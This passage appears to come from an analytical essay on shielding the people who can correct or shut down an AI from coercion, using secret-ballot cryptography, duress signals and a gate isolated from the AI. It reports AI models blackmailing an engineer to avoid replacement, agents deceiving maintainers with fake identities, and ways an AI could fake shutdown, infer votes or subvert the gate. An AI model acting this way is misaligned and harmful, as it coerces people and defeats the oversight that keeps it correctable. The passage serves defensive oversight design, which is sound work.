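Whether delaying the shutdown is worthwhile depends on how fast the AI does harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an emergency in which the AI does 100 units of harm a day, and a 1% chance that a coercer silences Ruth and causes 1,000 units of harm. A three-day delay that defeated every such coercer would prevent 10 units of harm a year on average but add 15. If the AI did 50 units of harm a day, the delay would add only 7.5 and be worthwhile. A delayed stop would not help in an emergency that did all its damage in the first hour.

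The council could offer both speeds, but Karl would only need to watch the fast one, and a lone corrector who used it would again have x = 1. A better arrangement would let one person order a delayed stop and require several to order an immediate one. Automatic limits could cover some of the fastest emergencies. For example, if the AI tried to disconnect a hospital, a separate device could cut the AI off without waiting for anyone, and there would be no corrector to threaten. But engineers can only set such limits for dangers they have foreseen.

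### Corrections that barely show

Many corrections don't require stopping the AI. Ruth could remove a permission it rarely uses or reduce its freedom gradually.

A gradual change is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose Karl judges the AI's activity by how much power it reroutes each day, and this amount follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. If Ruth's correction lowers the average by 1%, one day's figure gives him a δ of only about 0.04. But after 100 independent days, his estimate of the average is ten times as precise, and δ rises to about 0.38. A 10% cut would give him the same δ after one day.

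A correction this small leaves 99% of the activity in place. That might be acceptable if Ruth is adjusting an AI that works too aggressively, but not if the AI is sabotaging the grid. Removing an unused permission, by contrast, may prevent a great deal of harm later without any visible effect now. Correctors who expect trouble could therefore protect themselves by removing permissions before the AI needs them. Karl could still discover the change by prompting the AI to use the removed permission.

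### Blaming a fault

Ruth might tell Karl that the AI stopped because of a technical failure. Genuine faults act as unplanned cover events, but reliable systems rarely have them. If faults stop the AI on one day a year, c is 1/365 and δ is about 0.997. Suppose Karl thinks there is a 10% chance that Ruth will defy him today, and then the AI stops. He should be about 98% sure that she defied him.

If the coercer had ordered a shutdown, Ruth could claim that she sent the command and it failed. This excuse is more believable the more often the switch fails, but a switch that fails 5% of the time still leaves δ at 0.95. One that failed often enough to protect her would be dangerous in every emergency without a coercer.

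The operators would also have to support her story. If they announced the real cause, Karl would read it in the news, and if they invented a fault, engineers elsewhere might waste weeks looking for it. Once people learned that operators sometimes invent faults, they would be less likely to believe an honest report of one.

### An AI that pretends to comply

The AI could help deceive Karl into thinking Ruth had obeyed him. If he ordered her to shut it down, it could show a shutdown message and stop answering requests while it continued to balance the grid. If he ordered her to leave it running, she could shut it down and have a simpler program keep the power on and imitate its usual messages.

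A coercer who knew about this option would ask for evidence that is harder to fake. Karl could demand a blackout, or set the supposedly running AI a task that the simpler program could not do.

The greater objection is that the public relies on the same signs Karl does. If he cannot tell whether the AI is running, neither can a citizen, a journalist or a hospital manager, so they could not confirm a real shutdown when they most wanted to. Whoever maintained the pretence would also have to deceive any inspectors who verified shutdowns under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, or tell them the truth and make them worth threatening.

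It would also require an AI that can convincingly fake its own shutdown. Some signal would have to trigger this exception to the rule that a corrigible AI must not deceive its programmers, but an AI that wanted to avoid a real shutdown could fake one without the signal. Protecting Ruth this way would therefore weaken the main evidence of whether shutdown works. A simpler program that openly takes over whenever the AI stops would be much safer. It would keep the power on, so a coercer could not cause a blackout by forcing a shutdown.

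### Leaks through the wording of a correction

Corrections that carry content can reveal more than whether the AI stopped. A coercer can dictate an unusual pattern in the correction and then look for it, as with ThreeBallot slips. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* calls this the "Italian attack", after a practice once common in Sicily, in which coercers assigned each voter a particular pattern.

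Australian ballots are vulnerable because voters rank many candidates. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) explains that the coercer tells the voter to put his candidate first and then list unpopular candidates in a particular order. With ten candidates, the other nine can be ordered in 362,880 ways. If the coercer sees the completed ballots, for example as an election scrutineer, he can look for the order he chose. Unlike a vote for a random write-in name, this vote still helps his candidate.

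Karl could do the same with a correction. He might order Ruth to exempt his network from monitoring and to set five unimportant options to values he chooses. If each option has ten possible values, there are 100,000 combinations. The correction would then give him the exemption, and the combination he chose would identify the correction as hers.

Even if the text of corrections is kept secret, a coercer can check whether the AI carries them out by watching what it does. Karl could include an instruction to dim the street lights outside a certain warehouse at 3:17 every morning, then go there to see whether they dim.

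*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) proposes leaving some ballots unopened. Officials open ballots in random order until they have strong enough statistical evidence of who won. A coerced voter can then claim that the ballot her coercer demanded is among the unopened ones. Every ballot has the same chance of being opened, which is one reply to people who might object that the method is undemocratic.

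The method suits large elections better than small councils. Suppose Ruth's eight colleagues all vote to continue, and Karl orders her to submit an odd command instead. The trustees can stop once they have opened five votes to continue. If she obeys, the chance that they open her odd command before stopping is five in nine. If she defies him, there is no odd command to open, so the chance is zero. δ therefore falls only from 1 to about 0.56.

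A fixed menu of corrections is a stronger remedy, since Karl cannot demand wording that the gate will not accept. The menu must be short, for the same reason that ThreeBallot fails with many candidates. Each option must also be reasonably popular. Qiao and colleagues describe a coercer who casts a vote for a very unpopular candidate in the victim's name, then checks whether that candidate received any votes. Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues add that this attack can take a vote away from the coercer's main opponent even though the unpopular candidate has no chance of winning.

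Suppose the council publishes how many members chose each option, and Karl orders Ruth to pick a certain one. If each of her eight colleagues picks it with probability 25%, there is a 10% chance that none of them does. If Ruth doesn't pick it either, Karl will know from the count of zero that she defied him. If each colleague picks it with probability 1%, the chance that none does rises to 92%. Publishing each member's combination of choices creates the same risk, because five settings with three levels each allow 243 combinations, many of which will rarely be chosen. The council should therefore vote on each setting separately and never publish one member's choices together.

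Choosing a monitoring threshold from a fixed menu is less precise than setting it freely. If the best threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the nearest of four evenly spaced options would be off by 0.06 on average, and the nearest of ten by 0.025. Adding options improves the fit, but each option is then chosen less often, which makes it more useful as a signature.

A menu may also lack the correction that an unforeseen failure requires. A general option to pause the AI would buy time while someone wrote a new one. Correctors should not write it themselves, because Karl could order Ruth to propose an odd phrase and then watch for it. Technical staff could instead draft a few versions for the council to choose from. Karl would then have a reason to threaten the staff too, although colleagues who reviewed the drafts could question any phrase that seemed out of place.

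## Combining many correctors' inputs by secret ballot

A lone corrector cannot hide her choice from anyone who sees whether the AI stops, but a member of a council sometimes can. How well she can hide it depends on how many votes a correction needs, who counts them, and how much of the count the council publishes. On Ruth's council of twelve, each member approves or rejects a proposed correction, and the gate carries it out if at least t of the n members approve. Under this *threshold rule*, a missing vote counts as a rejection.

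### How many people a coercer needs

Karl needs t members to approve a correction to force it through when nobody else wants it. He needs n − t + 1 members to reject it or stay away to block it when everybody else wants it, because that leaves only t − 1 approvals. The two numbers add up to n + 1, or 13 for this council, so raising one lowers the other.

| Votes needed (t) | Members needed to force a correction | Members needed to block one | Extra members to force, if Karl controls three | Extra members to block, if Karl controls three |
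|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Honest correctors also make mistakes, which help Karl. Suppose he controls three of twelve correctors, and each of the other nine approves a necessary correction 95% of the time and an unnecessary one 5% of the time. If a correction needs seven approvals (t = 7), his three can block a necessary correction 0.8% of the time and force an unnecessary one 0.06% of the time. If it needs nine (t = 9), they can force an unnecessary one only about once in a million votes, but they can block a necessary one 37% of the time.

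The council could set a different threshold for each kind of correction. If pausing the AI took four votes and loosening its restrictions took nine, a coercer acting on the AI's behalf would need to control nine people either to block a pause or to loosen the restrictions. But Karl could cause a pause by coercing only four. I would accept that if the grid keeps running in a restricted mode during a pause, but not if a pause cuts off the power.

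### Counting votes without opening them

*Homomorphic encryption* lets people add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Keeler and Smyth show how a variant of ElGamal can count votes this way. An approval is 1 and a rejection is 0, and each member encrypts g raised to that number. Multiplying the encrypted votes then adds the exponents.

With the small key used earlier (prime 23, g = 2, public key 18), 2 stands for an approval and 1 for a rejection. Suppose Ruth and one colleague approve and another rejects, and their encrypted votes are (16, 8), (8, 3) and (9, 3). Multiplying the first parts modulo 23 gives 2, and multiplying the second parts the same way gives 3. The pair (2, 3) decrypts to 4, which is 2², so two members approved.

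Each vote needs a zero-knowledge proof that it contains 0 or 1. Otherwise a corrupt member could encrypt a 7 and pass a correction alone. This check is easy to leave out. *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting*, a forum post by the developer of an experimental voting system, acknowledges that the system's proofs do not stop a modified program from submitting an arbitrary number.

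As before, five trustees share the decryption key and any three can use it, so two corrupt trustees learn only the published total, while three could read every vote. *STAR-Vote* (2012), a design for polling-station voting terminals, uses a similar arrangement so that the remaining trustees can finish the count when others are unavailable. But trustees, like correctors, can also block the process. If three of the five refused to help, the other two would be too few to decrypt the total.

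With mixing, the servers shuffle the votes and the trustees then decrypt each one. This suits a menu of corrections better than a running total does, but it always reveals the full count. Secrecy again depends on one honest mixing server, and also on the trustees, since any three could decrypt the votes before the shuffle. Ali and Murray note that election organisers typically choose trustees who distrust each other, for example from competing parties.

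The third method, *secure multi-party computation*, lets several parties calculate a result from secret inputs without revealing them to each other. *Ordinos*, by Küsters, Liedtke and colleagues, uses it to hide the count even from the trustees. Voters' encrypted choices are first added together as before. The trustees then compare the encrypted totals and publish only the result, such as the winner's name, with proof that they calculated it correctly.

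A council of twelve has only thirteen possible totals, so it could use a simpler version built from tools already described:

1. The trustees divide the encrypted total by g⁷, then separately by g⁸, and so on up to g¹². If seven or more members approved, exactly one of the six results contains a 1.
2. They raise each result to a secret random power, which disguises every number except 1.
3. They shuffle the six results and decrypt them. If a 1 appears, the correction has passed, and nobody can tell which total produced it.

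None of these methods alone makes the vote coercion resistant, because Ruth's random number would still serve as a receipt. The council would therefore have to combine secret counting with fake credentials, adding up the valid votes while they are still encrypted. It would also have to hide the number of valid votes, as the repaired 2005 protocol can. Otherwise, Karl could enforce an order to abstain.

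### MACI and its coordinator

MACI, or Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, gives the whole job of counting to one coordinator and uses a blockchain to prevent cheating. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in 2019 in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*. It works in three steps:

1. Each voter registers a public key.
2. She posts encrypted messages on the blockchain. A message either casts a vote or replaces her key with a new one, and she signs it with her current key.
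3. After voting closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages in order, ignores any that carry an outdated signature, and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rules.

If Ruth replaces her key at nine and Karl makes her vote with the old one at noon, he sees her message appear on the blockchain, but the coordinator ignores it, so the old key works as a fake credential. If Karl takes her key before she replaces it, each of them will try to register a new one first, and Buterin gives the thief a 50% chance of succeeding.

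Only some of MACI's guarantees depend on an honest coordinator. According to *Welcome to MACI*, by PSE, the Ethereum group that developed the system, a dishonest coordinator cannot falsify the total or leave out a vote, but can see how everybody voted. In *2025 High Level Roadmap and recap*, ctrlc03 (2025), writing as the MACI team's leader, warns that the coordinator could collude with people who offer bribes. PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026* adds that a coordinator who disliked the result could refuse to publish it, and that one who lost the key could not finish the count.

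This would be a serious weakness for Ruth's council. Karl could threaten the coordinator instead of the correctors and learn how all twelve had voted. If he wanted the AI to keep running, he could order the coordinator to publish nothing. One person could then block a correction, whatever threshold the council had chosen. One absent member can also block the result in *BVOT* (2020), a scheme for boardroom votes, because nobody can compute the total until every vote is in.

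| Method | Who must be honest to keep votes secret | What a corrupt minority of trustees learns | Who can stop the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic counting | Three of the five trustees | The published count | Any three trustees |
| Mixing | Three of the five trustees and one mixing server | Every vote, but not whose it was | Any three trustees |
| Secure multi-party computation | Three of the five trustees | Only whether the correction passed | Any three trustees |
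| MACI | The coordinator | Not applicable, because the coordinator alone sees every vote | The coordinator |

Buterin called the centralisation unfortunate and suggested splitting the coordinator's role among several parties. ctrlc03 planned to start on this in 2025, but PSE's later review still listed the single coordinator among MACI's main shortcomings. The project's code repository was archived on 19 August 2026, according to the forum post on homomorphic counting.

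### What the result tells the coercer

Suppose Karl orders Ruth to reject a correction, and each of the other eleven members approves it independently with probability p. If the council publishes only whether it passed, her vote changes what he sees only when exactly t − 1 of the others approve. As with a lone corrector, her influence and his distinguishing advantage are the same number:

δ = C(11, t − 1) × pᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵗ

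Here C(11, t − 1) is the number of ways to choose t − 1 people from eleven. With p = 0.5 and t = 7, C(11, 6) = 462 and δ = 462 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.226.

If the council publishes the full count, Ruth's defiance always raises it by one. Karl's best rule is to suspect her when the count is higher than the most likely number of approvals from the others. δ is then the probability that exactly that many of the others approve, whatever the threshold.

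These are the values of δ, including what happens if Karl already controls three of the other members and makes them reject:

| What the council publishes | p = 0.5, t = 7 | p = 0.5, t = 9 | p = 0.95, t = 7 | p = 0.95, t = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0.226 | 0.081 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| Full count | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Pass or fail, Karl controls three | 0.109 | 0.004 | 0.051 | 0.66 |
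| Full count, Karl controls three | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The council should publish only whether the correction passed. Hiding the count doesn't help when opinion is evenly divided and t = 7, because the threshold falls where Ruth's vote is most likely to matter. But when nearly everyone agrees, publishing the count makes δ more than 5,000 times larger. If Ruth values acting freely at 10, as in the earlier examples, Karl could deter her with a punishment of about 18 when the count is public, but would need one of about 94,000 if he saw only the outcome.

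In a quiet week, when each colleague has a 5% chance of approving a shutdown, publishing only the outcome gives a δ of about 0.000006 with t = 7. This meets even the kidnapping example's requirement of less than 0.00001. But Ruth's influence is equally low, so her vote can rarely stop the AI when her colleagues see no reason to. A threat tied to the outcome would also still put her family at risk.

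Küsters and colleagues give a similar reason for hiding the count in boardrooms and juries, where members might not vote for their real preference if they knew it would become public. They note that the German Informatics Society and the German Research Foundation do not always publish full counts, to spare losing candidates embarrassment. *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) gives the example of a university senate election in which Alice promises to vote for Bob. If Bob receives no votes, everyone knows she broke her promise. Jamroga and colleagues, who proposed leaving some ballots unopened, suggest that revealing only the winner may give voters somewhat better deniability.

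Hiding the count only from the public gives weaker protection than hiding it from the authorities too. *Verifiable tally-hiding remote electronic voting* calls the weaker form *public tally-hiding* and presents a system, Kryvos, in which the authorities see the full count but publish only the result. Kryvos gives up some privacy to save computation. A council of twelve has little need for that saving, and any official who saw the count could pass it to Karl.

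Publishing only the outcome would hide the margin of victory and the turnout, which Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, consider essential for trust in a vote. They propose adding random noise to the count and correcting the announced outcome whenever the noise would have reversed it. If the council added a random whole number from −2 to 2, δ at p = 0.95 would fall from 0.57 to about 0.20, which is still nearly 1,900 times the value for publishing only the outcome with t = 7.

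### When the coercer already has people on the council

Karl knows how the three members he controls will vote, so only eight other votes can hide Ruth's. In an emergency where 95% of free members would approve, hiding the count had reduced δ to 0.0001 with t = 7, but δ rises to 0.051 if Karl's three members reject. With t = 9, it reaches 0.66, because the correction then needs all nine remaining members to approve, so if it passes, Karl knows Ruth defied him.

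He can also use his three votes to find out how Ruth voted. When each of the other eight is equally likely to approve or reject and t = 7, he learns most by having two of his members approve and one reject. Ruth's vote then decides the outcome if exactly four of the eight approve, which has a probability of 0.273. He learns as much from the outcome as he would from the full count.

Repeated votes also help Karl. Suppose t = 9, each of eleven free colleagues approves with probability one half, and the council votes twenty times on proposals he has told Ruth to reject. The chance that at least one passes is 49% if she obeys and 91% if she approves every time. His δ rises from 0.081 for one vote to at least 0.42 for twenty, even though he learns only whether each proposal passed. The council could limit how often a member may bring back a failed proposal, with an exception for new evidence.

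### Larger councils and shared opinions

A larger council gives each member more cover, but if the council publishes the count, δ falls slowly as members are added. When opinion is evenly divided, Ruth would need about 6,400 other voters to bring δ down to 0.01. If the council hides the count, δ falls much faster when the threshold is well above the expected number of approvals. With 48 members and t = 36, the same three-quarters majority as nine out of twelve, δ would be about 0.0004 instead of 0.081. Karl would need 13 people instead of four to block a correction. But he would have four times as many members to bribe or threaten, and the council would probably take longer to meet in an emergency.

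All these figures assume members decide independently, which people who read the same evidence rarely do. Suppose the evidence is alarming half the time, and each colleague approves with probability 0.95 when it is and 0.05 when it isn't. Each still approves half the time overall. If Karl has not seen the evidence, δ with t = 7 falls from 0.226 to about 0.00006 when the council publishes only the outcome, because the result is rarely close. If the council publishes the count, δ rises to 0.57, because most votes are nearly unanimous and one dissenter stands out.

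Factions, however, can expose a member's vote. If six colleagues always approve and the other five always reject, Ruth decides every vote with t = 7, so Karl has a δ of 1 even if he sees only the outcome. Adding members to the two factions would not protect her as long as the factions remained evenly matched. A council should therefore include some members who belong to no faction and whose votes are hard to predict.

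Unequal voting power can also reveal how individuals voted. If the chair's vote counted as 1.5 and everyone else's as 1, a published total ending in .5 would show that she had approved. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this on 3,844 votes in 31 DAOs, the blockchain organisations described earlier, where members' voting power depends on how many tokens they own. They found that exact totals would reveal a significant share of individual choices even if the ballots were secret. One method, practical on ordinary computers for up to about 45 voters, searches for the combination of voters whose weights add up to the total. Giving every corrector one equal vote removes this problem.

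### Discussion before the vote

A secret ballot can protect Ruth less if her colleagues have already said how they will vote. Suppose six of them argue for a correction and five against it, and each has a 95% chance of voting as they spoke. With t = 7, there is about a 62% chance that exactly six approve, so δ is 0.62 even if the council publishes only the outcome. Without the discussion, Karl would have to treat each of them as equally likely to vote either way, and δ would be 0.226. If nine had argued for the correction and two against, δ would be only 0.007, because her vote would rarely change the outcome.

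Her own remarks can put her at risk too. If she argued for a shutdown on Monday and Karl threatens her on Tuesday, he already knows she wants one. He could also order her to speak against it, which might change the votes of colleagues who trust her judgement, and a fake credential would not undo that.

PSE describes related problems in votes with a public running total. People tend to support whichever side appears to be winning, and they may fear retaliation from leaders or the community. Voters who control many votes can wait until the last moment and then reverse the result. But PSE also reports an argument for open voting. Busy or inexperienced voters can follow people they trust, and in 2024 members of the Compound blockchain project publicly urged each other to vote against a proposal they considered malicious. PSE does not think these advantages outweigh the benefits of private voting.

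Correctors need to discuss what the AI is doing, and a rule of silence could leave them voting on evidence that only two or three of them understood. A reasonable compromise would be to discuss the evidence openly but keep voting intentions private. Technical staff could present the case for and against each correction, and members could send questions through a mixing service to hide who had asked them. The council would not hold a trial vote or go around the table asking for opinions. Some information would still leak, since a colleague may recognise Ruth's way of writing and guess from a worried question how she will vote. Voting soon after the discussion would at least give Karl less time to use what he had heard.

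### Threatening many correctors at once

The values of δ given so far measure what Karl learns about one person, but he learns far more about a group. Suppose he threatens six of the twelve members and orders them all to reject a correction that needs seven votes. If the correction passes, at least one of the six must have defied him. The secret ballot conceals who did, but he can threaten to punish all six families.

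Ruth's vote may then depend on how she expects the other five threatened members to vote. Suppose each of the six members Karl has not threatened will approve with probability 0.95. If she expects the other five to obey him, her approval would raise the correction's chance of passing from zero to 74%, and she would be almost alone in putting all six families at risk. If she expects the five to vote freely, with the same 95% chance of approving, her vote changes the outcome only about once in 10,000 times, so obeying Karl would do almost nothing to protect her family. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so a council should agree in advance that members will vote on their own judgement under a mass threat, and rehearse it, although ballot secrecy means nobody can enforce the agreement.

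Bribery raises the same problem. Breckenridge and colleagues measure resistance to it with *B-privacy*, the smallest total bribe that gives someone a chosen probability of getting the result they want when payment can depend only on what the organisation publishes. For example, a briber might promise to pay if the winning margin exceeds 10%. Publishing each person's vote makes bribery cheapest, while publishing only the winner makes it most expensive. Breckenridge and colleagues analysed 3,582 proposals in 30 DAOs. Where at least five voters would have had to change sides to reverse the result, adding noise to the count made bribery about 4.1 times as expensive on average. Where a few members held most of the voting power, no way of publishing the result could help much.

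A threat can use the count in the same way. Karl could announce that he will hurt one hostage for every approval above three. Each extra approval would then add a victim, even if the correction was certain to pass without it. If the council published only the outcome, he could not carry out this threat as stated and would have to make a single threat tied to whether the correction passed.

A coercer who targets a group can also tolerate some uncertainty about each member. In a reply to Buterin's proposal, a commenter describes two MACI voters who each vote as a briber wants and then disable their keys. One hidden message earlier in the sequence might have changed either voter's key, but not both. The briber cannot tell which vote is genuine, but knows that at least one is, so he can pay each voter half price. Buterin replied that the standard software could change everybody's key as soon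 as voting opened, which would make such sequences hard to arrange. Correctors' software could likewise replace their credentials at the start of every vote.

The strongest practical defence against a mass threat may be that it is hard to keep secret. If each threatened corrector has a 20% chance of alerting someone, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 20% when Karl threatens one person to 74% when he threatens six. Kidnapping six families would also take many accomplices. But a state or an AI could send twelve threatening messages almost as easily as one, so the council would need a reporting channel that neither could block.

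## Hiding correctors' intentions from the AI that carries out the correction

A panic password protects its user only if the receiver is honest, as Clark and Hengartner assume. If Ruth's council sent its commands straight to the AI, the AI would be the receiver. It would see who had signalled duress and who had voted to stop it, even though it might itself be making the threats.

### What the AI can safely know

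If the AI is trustworthy and nobody else can read its records, it could receive the duress signal itself. It might respond better than a fixed procedure would. For example, it might notice that an empty house had started using electricity on the day Ruth's family disappeared.

A neutral AI has no stake in whether the council stops it, but Karl may find out what it knows. He could bribe a technician for its logs, or question it until it revealed which commands had been fake. It could also give Ruth away by treating her differently after a duress signal. The council should assume that Karl will learn anything such an AI knows, and tell it only about the corrections that pass.

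If the AI is the coercer, it should learn even those as late as possible, because advance notice of a shutdown would give it time to threaten someone or copy itself elsewhere.

The council may not know whether its AI is trustworthy or coercive, so it should plan for a coercive one. If the AI turns out to be trustworthy, little is lost, because a separate component can alert the police.

### Evidence that an AI might pressure people

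*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes experiments in which Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. Each model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The engineer was in effect a corrector, and the models were trying to force him to abstain.

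The experimenters deliberately left the models few options besides failure and harm, and noted that real deployments usually offer more. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of everyday behaviour, but they do show that the models could work out whom to threaten and with what.

Newer models do much better on this test. Anthropic claims that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed it without blackmailing anyone, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, collecting 48 responses. It reports refusals, some cut off by a length limit, and concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

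A perfect score can also mean that a model has learned the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on scenarios much like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked better. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test.

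AI agents have also put pressure on real people. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after a volunteer maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

The best-documented case comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI systems. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In ten of these attempts, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project, submitted malicious code, and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it.

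Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student* identifies the person who got in the agent's way as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas who had warned the project that the code was a trap. The agent denied this from one account, then created a second account to agree with the first, supposedly belonging to a German engineer called Lena Brandt. Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He stood by his warning, and the project's creator rejected the code.

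AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI cannot say for certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

The agent relied on a false impression of agreement rather than a threat. An AI could mislead Ruth's council the same way by inventing outside experts who all opposed a shutdown. Coercion-resistant voting would not help, because it protects a corrector who secretly disagrees with her orders, and the council members would have sincerely changed their minds.

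### A gate that the AI cannot see into

To keep individual choices from the AI, the council can run the gate on separate hardware and let the AI see only its output. No developer appears to have built this arrangement, but it could work as follows:

1. At a fixed time, each corrector sends an encrypted input from a terminal that the AI does not operate.
2. The gate discards inputs with invalid credentials and combines the rest using one of the secret counting methods.
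3. The gate sends the AI one message over a one-way link. It contains either the correction that passed or "no change", and is always the same length.
4. The AI carries out the correction. To shut the AI down, the gate cuts the power to its computers without sending a message first.

The AI never sees a name, a vote count or a voided command. The gate acts at a fixed time because the AI might otherwise work out who cast the deciding vote. If the gate acted as soon as the seventh approval arrived, at 3:03, and a camera showed that only Ruth was in the voting booth then, the AI would know that she cast it. Waiting until six o'clock prevents this but leaves the AI running for almost three more hours.

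An AI that has lost a permission can still punish Ruth itself, but one that has been powered off needs something else to act for it, such as an accomplice, a copy on another computer, or an email that will go out unless the AI keeps postponing it. The gate could reduce that risk by blocking the AI's outgoing messages well before any vote, on a regular schedule so that the block didn't reveal whether a vote was coming. But it could not recall messages already waiting on other companies' servers.

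### What the AI could still infer

Even with a perfect gate, the AI could study the correctors themselves. An AI steward may have answered their questions and managed their calendars for years.

Suppose the twelve correctors send questions through a mixing service before a vote, and the AI compares the writing style with their old emails. If Ruth is ten times as likely as any one colleague to write in the style of a given question, the chance that she wrote it rises from 1 in 12 to 10 ÷ (10 + 11), or about 48%. A second question from the same person, with equally strong and independent evidence, would raise it to about 90%. Staff could rewrite every question in a standard style without using the AI, but the content might still identify Ruth if she was the only engineer on the council.

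The AI could also predict votes from what correctors have said and done before. More reliable predictions would let it learn more from a close vote, which raises δ, but less from a lopsided one, which lowers δ. In the earlier example, where Ruth's colleagues split six to five and each was 95% predictable, δ was 0.62. If the AI could predict each vote with 99% reliability, δ would rise to 0.90. With a nine-to-two split in favour, the same improvement would reduce δ from 0.007 to about 0.00008.

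If the AI predicts that Ruth favours a shutdown, it can use that prediction to choose whom to threaten, but not to check whether she obeyed a threat. If exactly seven of the twelve correctors favour a shutdown, it can ignore the other five and concentrate on whichever of the seven has the most to lose.

The AI could also ask Ruth how she voted. Suppose her voice sounds strained 70% of the time when she lies about her vote and 30% of the time when she tells the truth. Her voice alone then gives the AI a δ of 0.4, however good the cryptography is. A much more capable AI might do far better by combining her voice with her typing rhythm, sleep and watch readings.

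The council could forbid correctors from discussing votes with the AI and have staff relay any necessary questions in writing. The rule would have to bind everyone, so that a refusal to answer revealed nothing. Correctors would also have to keep the AI out of their homes and phones, which would be a burden if it ran most household services. If the AI were far better than people at reading people, correctors could therefore plausibly hide what happens inside the booth and the gate, but it is much less plausible that they could hide their opinions or fear.

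### Whether the gate can stay out of reach

The gate can be less intelligent than the AI because it only has to check credentials, count votes and operate a switch. A small program on a dedicated computer can do that. But somebody has to write the program, repair the computer and supply the electricity. An AI that runs the grid could cut the gate's power, so the gate would need its own batteries.

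The AI is more likely to get in through software updates. In the AISI case, a vigilant human stopped the malicious code, and AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. If each update to the gate had a 1% chance of letting the AI in, monthly updates would give it a 91% chance of getting in at least once in 20 years, compared with 18% for yearly updates. Fewer updates would leave known faults unrepaired for longer, so the program should be small enough to need few repairs. The people who review each update should also meet in person, since the AI could invent an online persona like Lena Brandt.

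Using a second AI to guard the gate would be risky. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages. A guard built on the same model as the AI might similarly cooperate with it.

### Thornley's theorems on interfering with shutdown

In the blackmail tests, AI models sometimes resisted shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect resistance. In the paper's basic model, an AI can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The AI believes the chance of a press is g if it leaves the button alone, a lower number f if it tries to prevent a press, and a higher number h if it tries to cause one.

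His First Theorem is that an AI that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, while one that prefers to shut down will try to cause a press. Three of the theorem's six conditions are that the AI thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a better chance of an outcome it likes more, and has no objection to interfering with the button as such. The other three require its preferences to be consistent. The proof is intuitive, since preventing a press shifts probability from an outcome the AI likes less to one it likes more, with no downside for the AI.

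An AI that did not care whether it kept running would escape this result, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful AI will usually care. Thornley imagines an AI that prefers to discover more facts. It might run for a short or a long time and find between zero and five facts in either case, which gives 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. Then it must prefer a long run with three facts to a short run with three. If it can compare every pair of outcomes and its preferences are consistent, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairings.

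According to the Third Theorem, an AI patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now will in some cases give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it finding the 101. More patient AIs will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an AI useful.

Thornley lists promises and threats among the ways an AI might prevent a shutdown. In his model, threatening Ruth counts as prevention only if the AI believes the threat lowers the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. A coercion-resistant protocol would remove this reason to threaten her if it made f equal to g for every threat. Because f and g are the AI's own estimates, the protocol would have to convince the AI that no threat changes the chance of a press.

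Even a small remaining gap could matter. If the AI maximises expected value, values staying in operation at 1,000,000 and loses 1 by sending a threat, any gap larger than one in a million makes the threat worthwhile. Making a threat may also take an AI much less effort than it took Karl, who had to plan a kidnapping, because the AI may only need to send an email. Even if the gap is closed for threats, the AI could still try misleading arguments or hide behaviour that would prompt a shutdown.

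Developers could instead train the AI to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident this had worked, because the AI might learn to avoid only the specific methods its trainers tested. Kutasov and colleagues encountered this problem in practice with blackmail training. As an alternative, Thornley is exploring AI with incomplete preferences, which would not rank every pair of outcomes. His theorems describe idealised agents, so they do not prove that any particular trained model will threaten anyone.

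### The discretion problem

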